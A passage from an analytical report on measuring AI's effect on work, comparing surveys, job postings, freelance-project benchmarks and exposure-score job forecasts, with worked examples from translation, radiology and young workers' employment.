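This scale suits hybrid work better than a choice between automation and augmentation. In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers chose H3 more often than any other level. Editing was the only occupation in which workers mostly chose H5. Workers and experts agreed on the level for 26.9% of tasks, and for 47.5% the workers chose a higher level of human involvement than the experts thought necessary.

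Shao and colleagues interpret the difference as a preference for more human agency. But the question asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", so the answers are closer to predictions than preferences. The workers may have thought AI was less capable than the experts did, or known more about where their tasks go wrong. The experts also agreed with one another only moderately, at about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

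A level also doesn't show which steps the person does. One translator might write the first draft and have AI check it, while another might check a draft written by AI, and both could reasonably choose H3.

### New tasks that no answer can reveal

All three surveys can miss new tasks. Bick and colleagues offer each worker ten activities from O*NET, and Shao and colleagues ask for ratings of existing O*NET tasks. Anthropic's question about exposure doesn't use a list, but respondents answer by choosing a band, which doesn't show which tasks they had in mind. Wilmers and colleagues use the term "meta-work" for monitoring AI agents and building tools to track the agents' work. Someone who spends a day a week on meta-work could answer all three surveys honestly without their answers showing it.

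Work that AI creates can look like work done without AI. Suppose a translator has AI draft a manual and then checks the draft by eye. If a survey asks which activities they use AI for, the translator may tick translating but not checking, since they do the checking themselves. The survey would then record the checking as unaffected by AI, although AI has changed what it involves. Bick and colleagues found that only 7.9% of people who check materials or documents for accuracy or compliance use AI for it, compared with a predicted 27.6%. Some of the others may well be checking AI's output.

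Open-ended questions can pick up this work, as TaskNet's interviews and the Danish survey of chatbot users did. Shao and colleagues suggest going back to their audio transcripts to look for emerging tasks. The open-ended answers Anthropic collected could be used the same way, although someone would have to decide which tasks are new to the occupation and which are new only to the person.

### Errors in memory and in who answers

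Surveys also depend on what people notice and remember. Bick and colleagues treat their adoption rates as lower bounds because workers may not think of automatic writing suggestions as generative AI. People can also disagree about what counts as using it "regularly." Shao and colleagues warn that workers may not answer honestly because they worry about their jobs or surveillance, and a translator whose clients forbid AI has a reason not to admit using it.

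Anthropic could use its linked data to help measure errors of memory by asking people which tasks they used Claude for in the past week and comparing their answers with their sessions. This would leave out other companies' products and work done outside the chat, but it would show how often people forget use that their sessions recorded.

Selection errors are probably largest in Anthropic's survey, since it reaches only Claude users and drops the infrequent ones. Women were 12% of the linked sample. Over a third of respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found much lower expectations among US workers generally. Only 5% thought AI would be capable of at least four-fifths of their current work by 2030, compared with over half of Anthropic's own staff. The questions differ,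 but wording alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap between the survey's Claude users and US workers generally.

Shao and colleagues recruited workers through LinkedIn and through Prolific and Upwork, two websites where people take paid online work. The sample's mix of sectors resembled that of the US workforce, but people who find work online may be more comfortable with AI than others in the same occupation. Each participant rated about four tasks, and the average task received only seven or eight ratings.

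Bick and colleagues have the strongest sample of the three. Their respondents also come from a paid online panel, but their estimate of ChatGPT use closely matches one from a survey that recruited people by random address and included some without internet access. The main weakness is that their sample of about 14,000 workers, though large enough for reliable national figures, includes few people in an occupation as small as translation. The software that assigns occupations can also make mistakes, and a misclassified worker sees the wrong ten activities.

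An easy improvement to this survey would be to add an open-ended question about work that AI has added. Because the survey runs every quarter, the answers could also show roughly when a new task appeared and whether people were still doing it a year later.

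## Measuring work from job postings and finished products

Employers and clients describe work in their own words when they advertise jobs and commission projects. Researchers have used job advertisements to find out which tasks employers want people to do, and have given commissioned projects to AI systems to see whether a client would accept the result. Neither method has to start with O*NET's task list, although many studies end up using it.

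### Finding the tasks in an advertisement

A translation agency might advertise for someone to translate manuals, maintain glossaries and test its translation system before each update. A rater working from O*NET's list would probably never see the testing, but a program that reads the advertisement can detect it.

Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, analysed about 9.4 million US postings in this way. The postings come from Lightcast, which collects job advertisements from more than 220,000 websites. Lightcast had over 188 million postings for January 2021 to June 2025, too many to put through a language model, so the researchers grouped them by occupation, industry and seniority and drew 5% at random from each group.

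They scored each posting in four steps:

1. A small language model, Llama 3.1, lists between three and ten tasks. Its instructions are to use only what the advertisement describes and not to guess from the job title.
2. The same model matches each task to the skills that Lightcast found in the text. A task that needs specialized skills gets twice the weight of one that needs common skills.
3. Another model, GPT-5-nano, labels each task using the 50% test from the 2023 exposure scores.
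4. The weighted labels add up to a score between 0 and 1, with half credit for tasks that need extra software.

A February 2025 advertisement for a senior technical consultant yielded eight tasks. Seven had a weight of 2 and one a weight of 1, for a total of 15. Two of the tasks with weight 2 needed extra software and the other six tasks were directly exposed, so the score was (11 + 0.5 × 4)/15 = 0.87. One task was developing AI agents that search a company's documents. Few employers can have asked for that in 2021, and O*NET would need at least two surveys to add such a task and rate it.

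Averaged by occupation, the new scores correlate highly with scores based on O*NET. But they can differ between jobs in the same occupation. Senior postings had an average score of 0.58, compared with 0.43 for junior ones and 0.38 for intermediate ones. Some of that gap is presumably because senior jobs are more common in certain occupations. "Intermediate" is also a loose label, since Lightcast gives it to every posting that doesn't clearly mention seniority, and those made up 87% of the sample.

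### Changed jobs or a different mix of jobs

Average exposure fell from 0.404 before ChatGPT's release to 0.389 afterwards. Employers may have advertised fewer exposed jobs, or the same jobs with fewer exposed tasks. A fixed score for each occupation can detect only a change in the mix of jobs.

To separate the two, the researchers used a method that Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955. For each group of postings with the same occupation, industry and seniority, w is the group's share of all postings and E is its average exposure. The subscript 0 stands for 2021 and t for a later quarter. The change in average exposure is the sum of three parts:

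reallocation = Σ (wₜ − w₀) × E₀

redesign = Σ w₀ × (Eₜ − E₀)

interaction = Σ (wₜ − w₀) × (Eₜ − E₀)

Here is an invented labour market with two groups:

| | Share of postings, 2021 | Share of postings, 2025 | Exposure, 2021 | Exposure, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translators | 60% | 50% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Interpreters | 40% | 50% | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Average exposure falls from 0.44 to 0.35. Reallocation contributes −0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = −0.04, because a smaller share of postings is for translators. Redesign contributes 0.6 × −0.1 = −0.06, because translators' jobs now include less work that AI can do. The interaction is −0.1 × −0.1 = +0.01, because translators' lower exposure applies to a smaller share of postings.

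For the real postings, the researchers compared the size of the three parts from the third quarter of 2023 onwards:

| Postings | Reallocation | Redesign | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52.0% | 39.5% | 8.5% |
| Junior | 60.2% | 18.2% | 21.6% |
| Intermediate | 47.7% | 45.0% | 7.3% |
| Senior | 70.8% | 24.0% | 5.2% |

These percentages don't reflect whether each part raised or lowered exposure, so they aren't strictly shares of the decline. The same calculation gives 36%, 55% and 9% for the invented example.

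The redesign figure is the most useful result for the study of hybrid work, because nobody could have found it with a single score per occupation. But the total decline is small, at 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. A separate regression attributed about two-thirds of it to changes in the observable characteristics of the jobs on offer, and about 90% of that part to occupation. Combining fixed O*NET scores with a count of postings could therefore have revealed much of the decline.

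The timing also suggests that AI wasn't the only cause. Average exposure peaked in early 2022, and employers began to shift away from exposed senior jobs in the second quarter of that year, months before ChatGPT appeared. Rising interest rates may have been responsible, since many exposed jobs are in rate-sensitive sectors such as finance. When Wang and colleagues repeated the calculation within each sector, reallocation became smaller but redesign hardly changed. Redesign was close to zero until the third quarter of 2023, around when business versions of chatbots became available. This timing fits an effect of AI better, although the researchers don't treat it as proof.

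### The trouble with advertisements

Employers write postings to attract applicants, and no common standard governs their quality. One agency may list every duty it can think of, while another reuses the text of its last posting. A posting also describes the job an agency hopes to fill, which may differ from what the new translator ends up doing and from what its current translators do.

Some of the apparent redesign could therefore reflect a change in how employers write postings. If human resources staff began drafting them with chatbots in 2023, the wording could have changed across millions of postings while the jobs stayed the same. In *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) describe postings as a source on employers' current expectations and recommend analysing them separately from evidence of what people do.

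Job postings can still be useful because they show differences within occupations and change quickly. Researchers can compare two translation jobs advertised in the same week, or the same agency's postings a year apart. Exaggeration also matters less when measuring change, as long as employers exaggerate about as much each year. They may not, but researchers could test this by checking the postings against other records of the same jobs.

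### Linking advertised tasks to pay

The payroll company ADP can make one such link because it has both its clients' postings and their workers' wages. *Unbundling jobs* (Richardson and Wang, July 2026) reports first results from a project by ADP and Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. The researchers started with more than 5 million postings linked to over 9 million workers, then selected about 7,000 workers in certain information technology jobs at more than 600 employers. They followed these workers from 2019 to 2025, which gave over 20,000 yearly observations.

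The researchers identified 25 activities in the postings and estimated how pay varied with each one, after accounting for age, gender, year and employer. Designing databases and advising others on technology were associated with higher pay, while monitoring systems, maintaining equipment and diagnosing problems were associated with lower pay.

They also compared 2023–2025 with 2019–2022 and found that five activities had lost value:

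- Diagnosing system or equipment problems
- Developing models of systems, processes or products
- Documenting technical designs, procedures or activities
- Setting up computer systems and networks
- Explaining technical details of products or services

Developing models and explaining technical details were still associated with higher pay over the whole period, so an activity can lose value and remain well paid. An exposure score couldn't show the loss of value or the higher pay.

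Richardson and Wang call the work an early proof of concept, which seems right. They don't report the size of any premium or decline. A premium also isn't exactly the price of a task, because people who design databases may have more training than people who monitor them. Chatbots could plausibly make documentation and explanations cheaper, but it is less clear why they would reduce the value of setting up a network, so other changes in the technology industry may explain part of the list.

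### How O*NET comes back in

Both posting studies sort employers' own words into O*NET categories. The ADP–Stanford study uses 25 activities, all of them O*NET intermediate work activities. A posting that asks for someone to test AI agents would have to fit one of these, perhaps analysing the performance of systems, or go uncounted.

Wang and colleagues keep the tasks in the employers' wording, but Lightcast assigns every posting to an O*NET occupation, and the division between reallocation and redesign depends on those assignments. O*NET puts translators and interpreters in the same occupation. In the invented example, if both groups had the same industry and seniority, Wang and colleagues would treat them as a single group whose exposure fell from 0.44 to 0.35, and would count the whole change as redesign, although part of it came from hiring more interpreters. The opposite error is possible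 if an employer adds so much software testing to a translator's job that Lightcast assigns the posting to a different occupation. The redesigned job would then look like reallocation.

This makes postings less useful than they could be for studying re-bundling, because their raw text shows which tasks employers combine. Freelance postings may be especially informative because each describes a single project. In November 2026, OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork reported that clients were combining tasks in new ways. AI-related projects also had larger budgets and more hours.

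### Giving AI the whole project

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, which tests whether AI can complete freelance work from start to finish, also takes its projects from Upwork. It describes 240 projects, each with a client's brief, the input files and a professional's finished work. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. Reviewers compare the AI's version with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

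When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the test in October 2025, the best AI agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, though *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) gives 16.1%. Newer models have come out since, so the best current rate is probably higher.

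Better models weren't the only reason for the rise. The original spending limit was $30 per project, while Fable 5 could spend $150. The newer systems also had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a separate AI agent that criticized drafts until it approved one or the money ran out. This agent did some of the checking that people do in hybrid work.

OpenAI's GDPval, also from 2025, covers more conventional office work. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* explains that professionals with an average of 14 years' experience helped design its tasks, which come from 44 occupations. Experts then compare the AI's document, spreadsheet or slides with a professional's. GPT-4o won or tied in 13.7% of comparisons and GPT-5 in nearly three times as many, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. TechRadar's *Claude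 just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* reported that Claude Opus 4.1 was the best model at the time.

More recent results mostly compare AI models with one another. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, adapted GDPval to rate models on the Elo scale. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, so evaluators should prefer Astra's work to Sol's about 44% of the time. The rating doesn't show whether either model's work would satisfy an employer. OpenAI published no GDPval result of its own for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article.

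Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own employees' work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the two leading models met about 65% of the marking criteria on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that even the newest models did not meet the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff. The 65% is not comparable with the Remote Labor Index's 15.8%, because Epoch AI's measure gives credit for partly successful work and the index doesn't.

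### What a finished project shows

One Remote Labor Index project requires a dimensioned floor plan of a bathroom, several furniture layouts and realistic images of the new design. The starting materials are a scanned plan, site photographs and measurements. Someone rating a task list might judge separately whether AI can draft plans and whether it can produce images, but the client also needs the images to show the same room as the plan.

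GPT-5.5 failed this way. It submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A rater who saw only the picture might have passed the work.

Among the failures in the original test, 35.7% involved incomplete work and 14.8% involved inconsistencies, such as a house that changed between views. These problems are easy to miss when rating tasks one at a time. But the most common problem, at 45.6%, was simply poor quality, which a test of separate tasks could also have found. (The categories overlap.)

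Finished projects also help test whether the time work takes people is a good guide to what AI can do. In the Remote Labor Index, AI was no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken people longer. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they can't reliably transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

Judging the results is expensive, however. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human reviewers passed 6.25%. It still ranked the models well, so it could help track progress between full human evaluations.

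### What a finished project leaves out

Before a translator starts on a manual, someone has to find out which edition the client needs, who will read it and what to do if the German original contains an error. The translator may negotiate the deadline, and may have to answer for a mistranslated warning a year later. A test that starts with a complete brief and ends when the files are graded omits this work. The Remote Labor Index also excludes physical work and projects that require direct contact with clients. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on such tests to correlate with real usefulness, but argue that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could automate a whole profession.

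Hua and colleagues propose that anyone reporting a score should state which work activity the test represents, under what conditions, and what the evaluators judged. They apply this to a GDPval task in which AI has to create a tool for assessing the risk of applicants for US government grants. The task fixes the role, the reference materials and the form of the result in advance. In their view, a good score shows that AI can produce the specified tool, which is mainly design and inspection work. It doesn't show that AI can administer grants, because the task doesn't include using the tool to review an application, approving it or recording later changes.

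Tests of finished work also measure hybrid work poorly, because they compare AI working alone with a person working alone. Suppose an AI system translates a 200-page manual with three serious errors. The project fails, but a translator who needed one day to find and correct the errors might still save two weeks. If the system makes no errors, the project passes, but the score leaves out the time reviewers spent checking the translation. People who use AI can therefore save a lot of time even when the automation rate is low, and may still have a lot of checking to do when it is high. The tests could measure hybrid work by giving some professionals the AI's draft and recording how long they take to make it acceptable.

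Some of this research also relies on O*NET. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's performance on over 6,000 tasks derived from O*NET. Hua and colleagues built their own list of 18 work activities from 12,464 O*NET task statements, but they warn that a test organized around predefined activities may be too closely tied to existing ways of working. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticize broad tests for choosing fields by their share of GDP or from O*NET. Their own test covers fields where they expect the best AI to matter most, and leaves out government and real estate. That may be sensible for tracking the best models, but it gives a less complete picture of work.

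### Comparing the five methods

The methods differ most in which changes they can detect.

| Method | Unit observed | New tasks | Merged tasks | Non-users | Speed of update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | Conversation or session | Only if researchers group the conversations without O*NET | Partly, if one session contains all the steps | Missing | Days to months |
| Surveys | Worker's answers about set activities | Only with open-ended questions | Rarely | Included | Quarterly at best |
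| Interviews | Worker's own account of the job | Yes | Yes, if the interviewer asks about the steps | Included | Slow, as each update needs new interviews |
| Job postings | Advertised job | Yes, once employers mention them | Shows tasks combined in one job, but not steps done together | Included, but rarely identifiable | Daily in principle |
| Finished products | Completed assignment | Only if the test's designers include them | Judges the combined result, but not how the steps merged | Not measured | Fast for new models, slow for new assignments |

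## What the old categories get wrong in job forecasts

To turn an exposure score into a job forecast, a forecaster has to assume how much of the exposed work AI will take over, how soon, and what employers will do with the time saved. An error in the task list or in any of these assumptions can make the forecast wrong.

### Four errors that come from the categories

| Cause | Effect on the forecast | Example |
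|---|---|---|
| The list lacks tasks that AI has created | Overstates net job loss | A translator's hours of instructing and checking the system don't count |
| The score ignores how tasks depend on each other | Ranks occupations wrongly | Two occupations get the same score, but employers can split up only one of the jobs |
| Each occupation has a single average | Hides differences between workers | Junior translators lose first drafts while agencies hire senior reviewers |
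| A classifier files AI use under the wrong occupation | Points to the wrong workers | A translator's request for smoother English counts as editors' work |

Leaving out tasks doesn't always make job losses look too large, as the mixed results from TaskNet showed. But work that exists because of AI, such as checking its output, mostly needs people at first, so leaving it out overstates the net loss. Translators could still do badly even if there is no net loss. For example, an agency that dismisses five translators and hires five people to test its translation system has the same number of employees as before.

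Ignoring how tasks depend on one another can bias forecasts in either direction. Rating steps separately can underestimate the time saved by checking several at once, while a task that AI can't do may become more valuable once AI does the rest. Some occupations will therefore rank too high and others too low, even if the national total is about right.

An accurate average can also mislead. Suppose an agency with 20 junior translators and 80 senior ones cuts the juniors to 15 and increases the seniors to 84. Total employment falls by 1%. A forecaster who predicted exactly that would have missed the loss of a quarter of the junior jobs.

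Classifying AI use under the wrong occupation mainly shifts measured exposure from one occupation to another. A government that used such figures to plan retraining could set a suitable total budget and still direct the money to the wrong workers.

### Errors that a better list would not fix

If a forecaster had a perfect, up-to-date list of what every worker does, any remaining error in the forecast would come from other sources, most often the speed of adoption or the business cycle.

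Adoption can be slow even where AI works well. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* cites Census Bureau data showing that fewer than a fifth of US firms used AI in any capacity. A forecast that assumed every translation agency would adopt AI at once could be right about how the work changes but predict the effect on jobs several years too early.

The effects of the business cycle are harder to separate from those of AI because the two changed at about the same time. US interest rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) found that the risk of unemployment in the most exposed occupations started to rise after a low point in early 2022, then stabilized in the quarters after the release. Anyone comparing early 2022 with 2023 would have seen exposed workers doing worse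 and could easily have blamed ChatGPT. According to Brookings, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet found similar timing in job postings and think interest rates fit it better than AI does.

### Why one study found 47% and another 9%

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's 2013 paper, *The Future of Employment*, put 47% of US jobs at high risk of computerization. With the help of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as either fully automatable or not. They then used nine O*NET characteristics, such as originality, persuasion and finger dexterity, to estimate the probability of computerization for each of 702 occupations. They counted every job in an occupation as high risk if that probability was above 70%.

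Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn kept the 70% threshold in 2016 but got about 9%. They used an international survey in which individual workers report what they do, so two bookkeepers could get different risk estimates.

Scoring whole occupations instead of individual workers can greatly change how many workers a forecast counts as high risk. Suppose high risk means above 70%, and that out of 100 bookkeepers, 10 do only routine work and have a 95% risk, while the other 90 also deal with clients and have a 69% risk. The average is 71.6%, so a score for the whole occupation puts all 100 at high risk, while individual scores put only 10 there. The average risk is the same in both cases, but the count differs tenfold because averaging moves the other 90 workers from just below the threshold to just above it.

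Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn's statistical method probably widened the gap further. They estimated how Frey and Osborne's scores related to the tasks workers reported, and predictions from such a model tend to bunch towards the middle, which leaves fewer workers above 70%. Letting tasks vary within an occupation was a real improvement, but it probably doesn't explain the whole difference between 47% and 9%.

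Later employment data don't show which figure was better. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, note that the Brookings Institution, BLS and the OECD applied exposure estimates and found no significant fall in employment in highly exposed occupations. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2025) also wrote that the widespread effects people had feared in the 2010s had not appeared. These findings would count heavily against 47% if it were a forecast of jobs lost within a decade, but Frey and Osborne said they were making "no attempt to estimate the number of jobs" that would actually disappear, and they gave no definite date. Both studies examined what machines could do to existing work, so neither estimated a net change in employment.

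### Radiologists and the reading of scans

Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remarks about radiologists did include a date, and they combined a prediction about technology with advice about jobs. According to Chicago Booth Review, he wasn't wrong about the technology. AI products now spot possible tumours, measure organs, sharpen blurry images and help draft reports. His advice to stop training radiologists has held up much worse. The American College of Radiology calls the shortage of radiologists a "crisis", and some hospitals and imaging centres have had backlogs of more than a month.

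Hinton treated reading scans as if it were a radiologist's whole job. A list of radiologists' other tasks would have corrected him, even though people often use radiology to argue against task-based forecasts. But the list would not have shown whether a hospital could separate reading scans from the other tasks, which depends on how much the tasks rely on each other.

The number of jobs also depends on demand. Suppose radiologists spend half their time reading scans, and AI halves the time that reading takes. Each patient then needs 25% less of a radiologist's time, but if the number of patients rises by a third, the hospital needs as many radiologists as before. A forecaster with perfect data on radiologists' tasks would still have to predict the demand for scans.

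### What exposure scores have predicted

Frank and colleagues tested a decade of exposure scores against unemployment insurance records from every US state. For each occupational group, state and month from 2010 to 2020, they calculated:

unemployment risk = people receiving benefits / (people receiving benefits + people employed)

If 300 people who last worked in an occupational group receive unemployment benefits and 9,700 people are working in it, the group's unemployment risk is 3%. This measure can show job losses that don't appear in employment totals. In Nebraska, for example, unemployment risk in computer and mathematical occupations rose at the same time as employment.

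Single scores predicted unemployment risk poorly. They also overlapped little, with one score explaining on average only about 11% of the variation in another. A combination of scores did much better, explaining 29.8% of the variation in unemployment risk by itself, according to Lund and colleagues. Adding it to a model that already included education, skills and regional differences raised the share explained by 18 percentage points, to 75.5%.

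Any model should improve somewhat when it gets more variables, but 18 points is a large gain for one that already has so much information. Frank and colleagues suggest that the scores capture different aspects of exposure. That makes sense, because some are about computerization in general and others are about machine learning or language models.

The result is less informative about particular jobs because the unemployment data cover only broad groups. Translators, for example, share a category with designers, actors and athletes. The records also end in 2020, before ChatGPT was released. If a score for language models helps explain unemployment in 2014, it must reflect some lasting feature of the occupations. And because the scores are mostly based on O*NET descriptions of jobs, combining them may not remove O*NET's errors.

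A more recent test used an exposure index that Dominski and Lee update as AI improves. Lund and colleagues report that Dominski and Lee linked the index to the government's monthly household survey and compared late 2022 and early 2023 with the same period two years later. Ten additional points of exposure were associated with a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points. That seems very large compared with payroll records, which show employment still growing in the most exposed occupations.

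### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used those payroll records, which come from ADP, to study workers of different ages. It reported in November 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to their peers in less exposed ones. The August 2026 update put the figure at 19%.

The 16% and 19% figures measure different things, so the difference between them isn't a three-point rise. The 16% comes from a regression that adjusts for events at each firm, while the 19% is a simple comparison. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) divided occupations into five groups by their 2023 exposure scores. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of young workers fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81,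 so young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups was 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other three. By this measure, the gap was 15% in the July 2025 data, so it has widened by four points.

Older workers had no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample. A forecaster looking only at occupations could have concluded that almost nothing had happened. The 2023 scores, built from a fixed task list, helped the researchers find the occupations where young workers were doing badly, but no one could have predicted from them that the effect would depend on age.

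The gap arose because employers hired fewer young workers in exposed occupations. Young workers already in those jobs were no more likely than before to leave or lose them. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people used Claude mostly for automation. This fits the idea that AI is replacing some junior work, though the usage figures come from logs in which conversations can be assigned to the wrong occupation.

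Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap, and their own checks give reasons for caution. Without adjustments, young workers' employment in the most exposed group fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed group. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates hardly changed this figure, but adjusting for the share of college graduates cut it to about 9 points. The smaller figure could mean that something else was hurting graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. It could also mean that AI replaces the kind of knowledge people learn at college, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

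The gap also began to move before ChatGPT. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, gaining about 13 points on the least exposed group by mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. Roughly 13 of those points only reversed the earlier gain, but the other 17 are harder to explain as a return to normal.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the data. The researchers compared ADP's records with the American Community Survey, a large government survey, for 2022 to 2024. The figures show how young workers' employment in the most exposed group changed relative to the least exposed group, in percentage points:

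| Industries | ADP | American Community Survey |
|---|---|---|
| All | −13.2 | −2.2 |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |

The two sources agree closely on the office-based industries where people would most expect AI to matter. They disagree completely on education, health and public administration, where changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain some of the difference. ADP's sample also has too many large firms, so it could miss young people who found work at small ones. Applying the 19% figure to the whole country would be unwise.

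### Why Yale found no clear signal

On 14 October 2026, the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, reported no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment. It also found that changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed AI's arrival, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

Much of this agrees with the payroll study, which also found no widespread job losses. Researchers disagree about whether a smaller group is already losing out. Their choice of AI measure probably explains little of the disagreement, because each team got much the same answer with several measures. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five other exposure measures, young workers' employment still fell by 10% to 13% in the most exposed group. Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025), in an analysis for the Economic Innovation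 Group, also tried five measures and consistently failed to find the harm many people expected. As Brookings recounts, unemployment had risen less in the more exposed occupations.

The choice of measure can still matter for particular estimates. Several clerical occupations rank high on exposure but low on actual use, so they would count among the less affected in a study of use. Yin and colleagues also found that changing the AI model that rates the tasks made some estimated effects on individuals 2.4 times as large. At the county level, the same change turned a statistically significant negative effect into a positive one that was not significant.

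The ages and outcomes that researchers study probably matter more. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of ADP's sample, so even a large fall in their employment barely affects the total. Unemployment is also a poor way to detect a fall in hiring. Official statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who never gets a first job as a translator doesn't count as an unemployed translator. If the graduate takes a job in a shop, they don't count as unemployed.

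That may help explain why Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. They found no significant increase even when they included people who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed. In the payroll data, young workers' employment grew in less exposed occupations, which made up for most of the losses elsewhere and left the total about 2% lower. So both findings could be right. But if young people are finding other work fairly easily, the 19% figure overstates the harm, at least in the short run.

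### How official projections use exposure scores

Each year BLS projects employment ten years ahead for about 800 occupations across about 300 industries, without trying to predict recessions. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* describes the method, which starts from historical trends and assumes that productivity and technology will keep advancing much as they have before. BLS doesn't convert exposure scores into job losses. It adjusts particular occupations, generally only where it finds convincing evidence of a change.

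BLS uses exposure scores to help decide which occupations to investigate. According to a BLS presentation, it first used Felten's scores and later those of Eloundou and colleagues. Its economists then draw on published research and interviews with experts to study how AI might change the number of people each industry needs in those occupations. Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025) explain the approach through case studies in *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*. In the round of projections they describe, BLS (2025) projected that employment would grow by 5.2% for lawyers and 1.2% for paralegals and legal assistants by 2033.

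With this method, a mistake in O*NET's task list affects a projection less directly than it would if BLS multiplied jobs by exposure. But if the mistake makes an occupation's score too low, BLS may not investigate it, and the projection will mostly continue the past trend. An occupation too new to have its own code can't get its own projection.

The four AI exposure categories that BLS published in August 2026 are a separate product. BLS ranked occupations on each of its five sources, took one median rank from the three theoretical measures and another from the two usage measures, and grouped occupations with similar results. The top category has 206 occupations, as TechInformed reported, or about a quarter of the 831 that BLS classified. The theoretical measures assume AI no more capable than it was in mid-2023. The usage measures come from Claude and Copilot logs, so misfiled conversations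 could raise or lower an occupation's rank.

The Upjohn Institute's *AI exposure and the future of work* compared a different exposure measure with the BLS projections to 2033. BLS projected that employment would grow in many exposed occupations, including accounting and engineering, but shrink for data entry and payroll clerks. This is a reason not to treat exposure as job loss, but it doesn't test exposure scores, because the projections are themselves estimates and BLS used exposure scores to prepare them.

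### How much of the error comes from the categories

Even with perfect records, it is difficult to determine how much each cause contributed to a forecast's error, because their effects multiply. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to cut translators' hours by 25% and their jobs by the same proportion. The new work of instructing the AI and checking its output reduces the saving to 10%. Only half of translators adopt AI, which reduces the average saving to 5%, and demand for translation then grows by 3%. Employment falls by about 2%, so the forecast was wrong by about 23 percentage points.

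How much of that comes from the task list depends on which mistake one corrects first:

| Corrected first | Error from the task list | Error from adoption | Error from demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task list | 15 points | 5 points | 2.9 points |
| Adoption | 7.5 points | 12.5 points | 2.9 points |

The list accounts for about two-thirds of the error in the first row and one-third in the second. Averaging the two gives roughly half, but averaging is only a convention.

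Frank and colleagues, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, and Yin and colleagues each test part of the problem, but none of them works out what share of a forecast's error comes from the taxonomy. Frank and colleagues compare scores with one another, and Yin and colleagues change the rater while keeping the tasks the same. Brynjolfsson and colleagues come closest, though unintentionally. When they improved how they match ADP's occupation codes to exposure scores and filled in missing codes, their simple comparisons stayed much the same, but their estimates within firms changed more. Occupation codes can therefore affect a result even when the task list stays the same, though this doesn't show how much they affect forecasts in general.

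A direct test would be to rerun an old forecast with a newer task list, keeping its assumptions about adoption and demand the same. If the new forecast were more accurate, the improvement would be a reasonable estimate of the error caused by the old list. O*NET's past releases make this possible in principle, but only for occupations whose tasks O*NET has properly resurveyed since the forecast. The test would also miss any new work that the later survey failed to find.

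## What the old categories get wrong in productivity forecasts

Forecasts of how much AI will raise productivity often start from a task list too. The forecaster estimates the share of the economy's work that AI will affect and multiplies it by the average cost saving on that work. Published forecasts range from about 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth a year, although they all use O*NET's tasks.

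### Hulten's theorem

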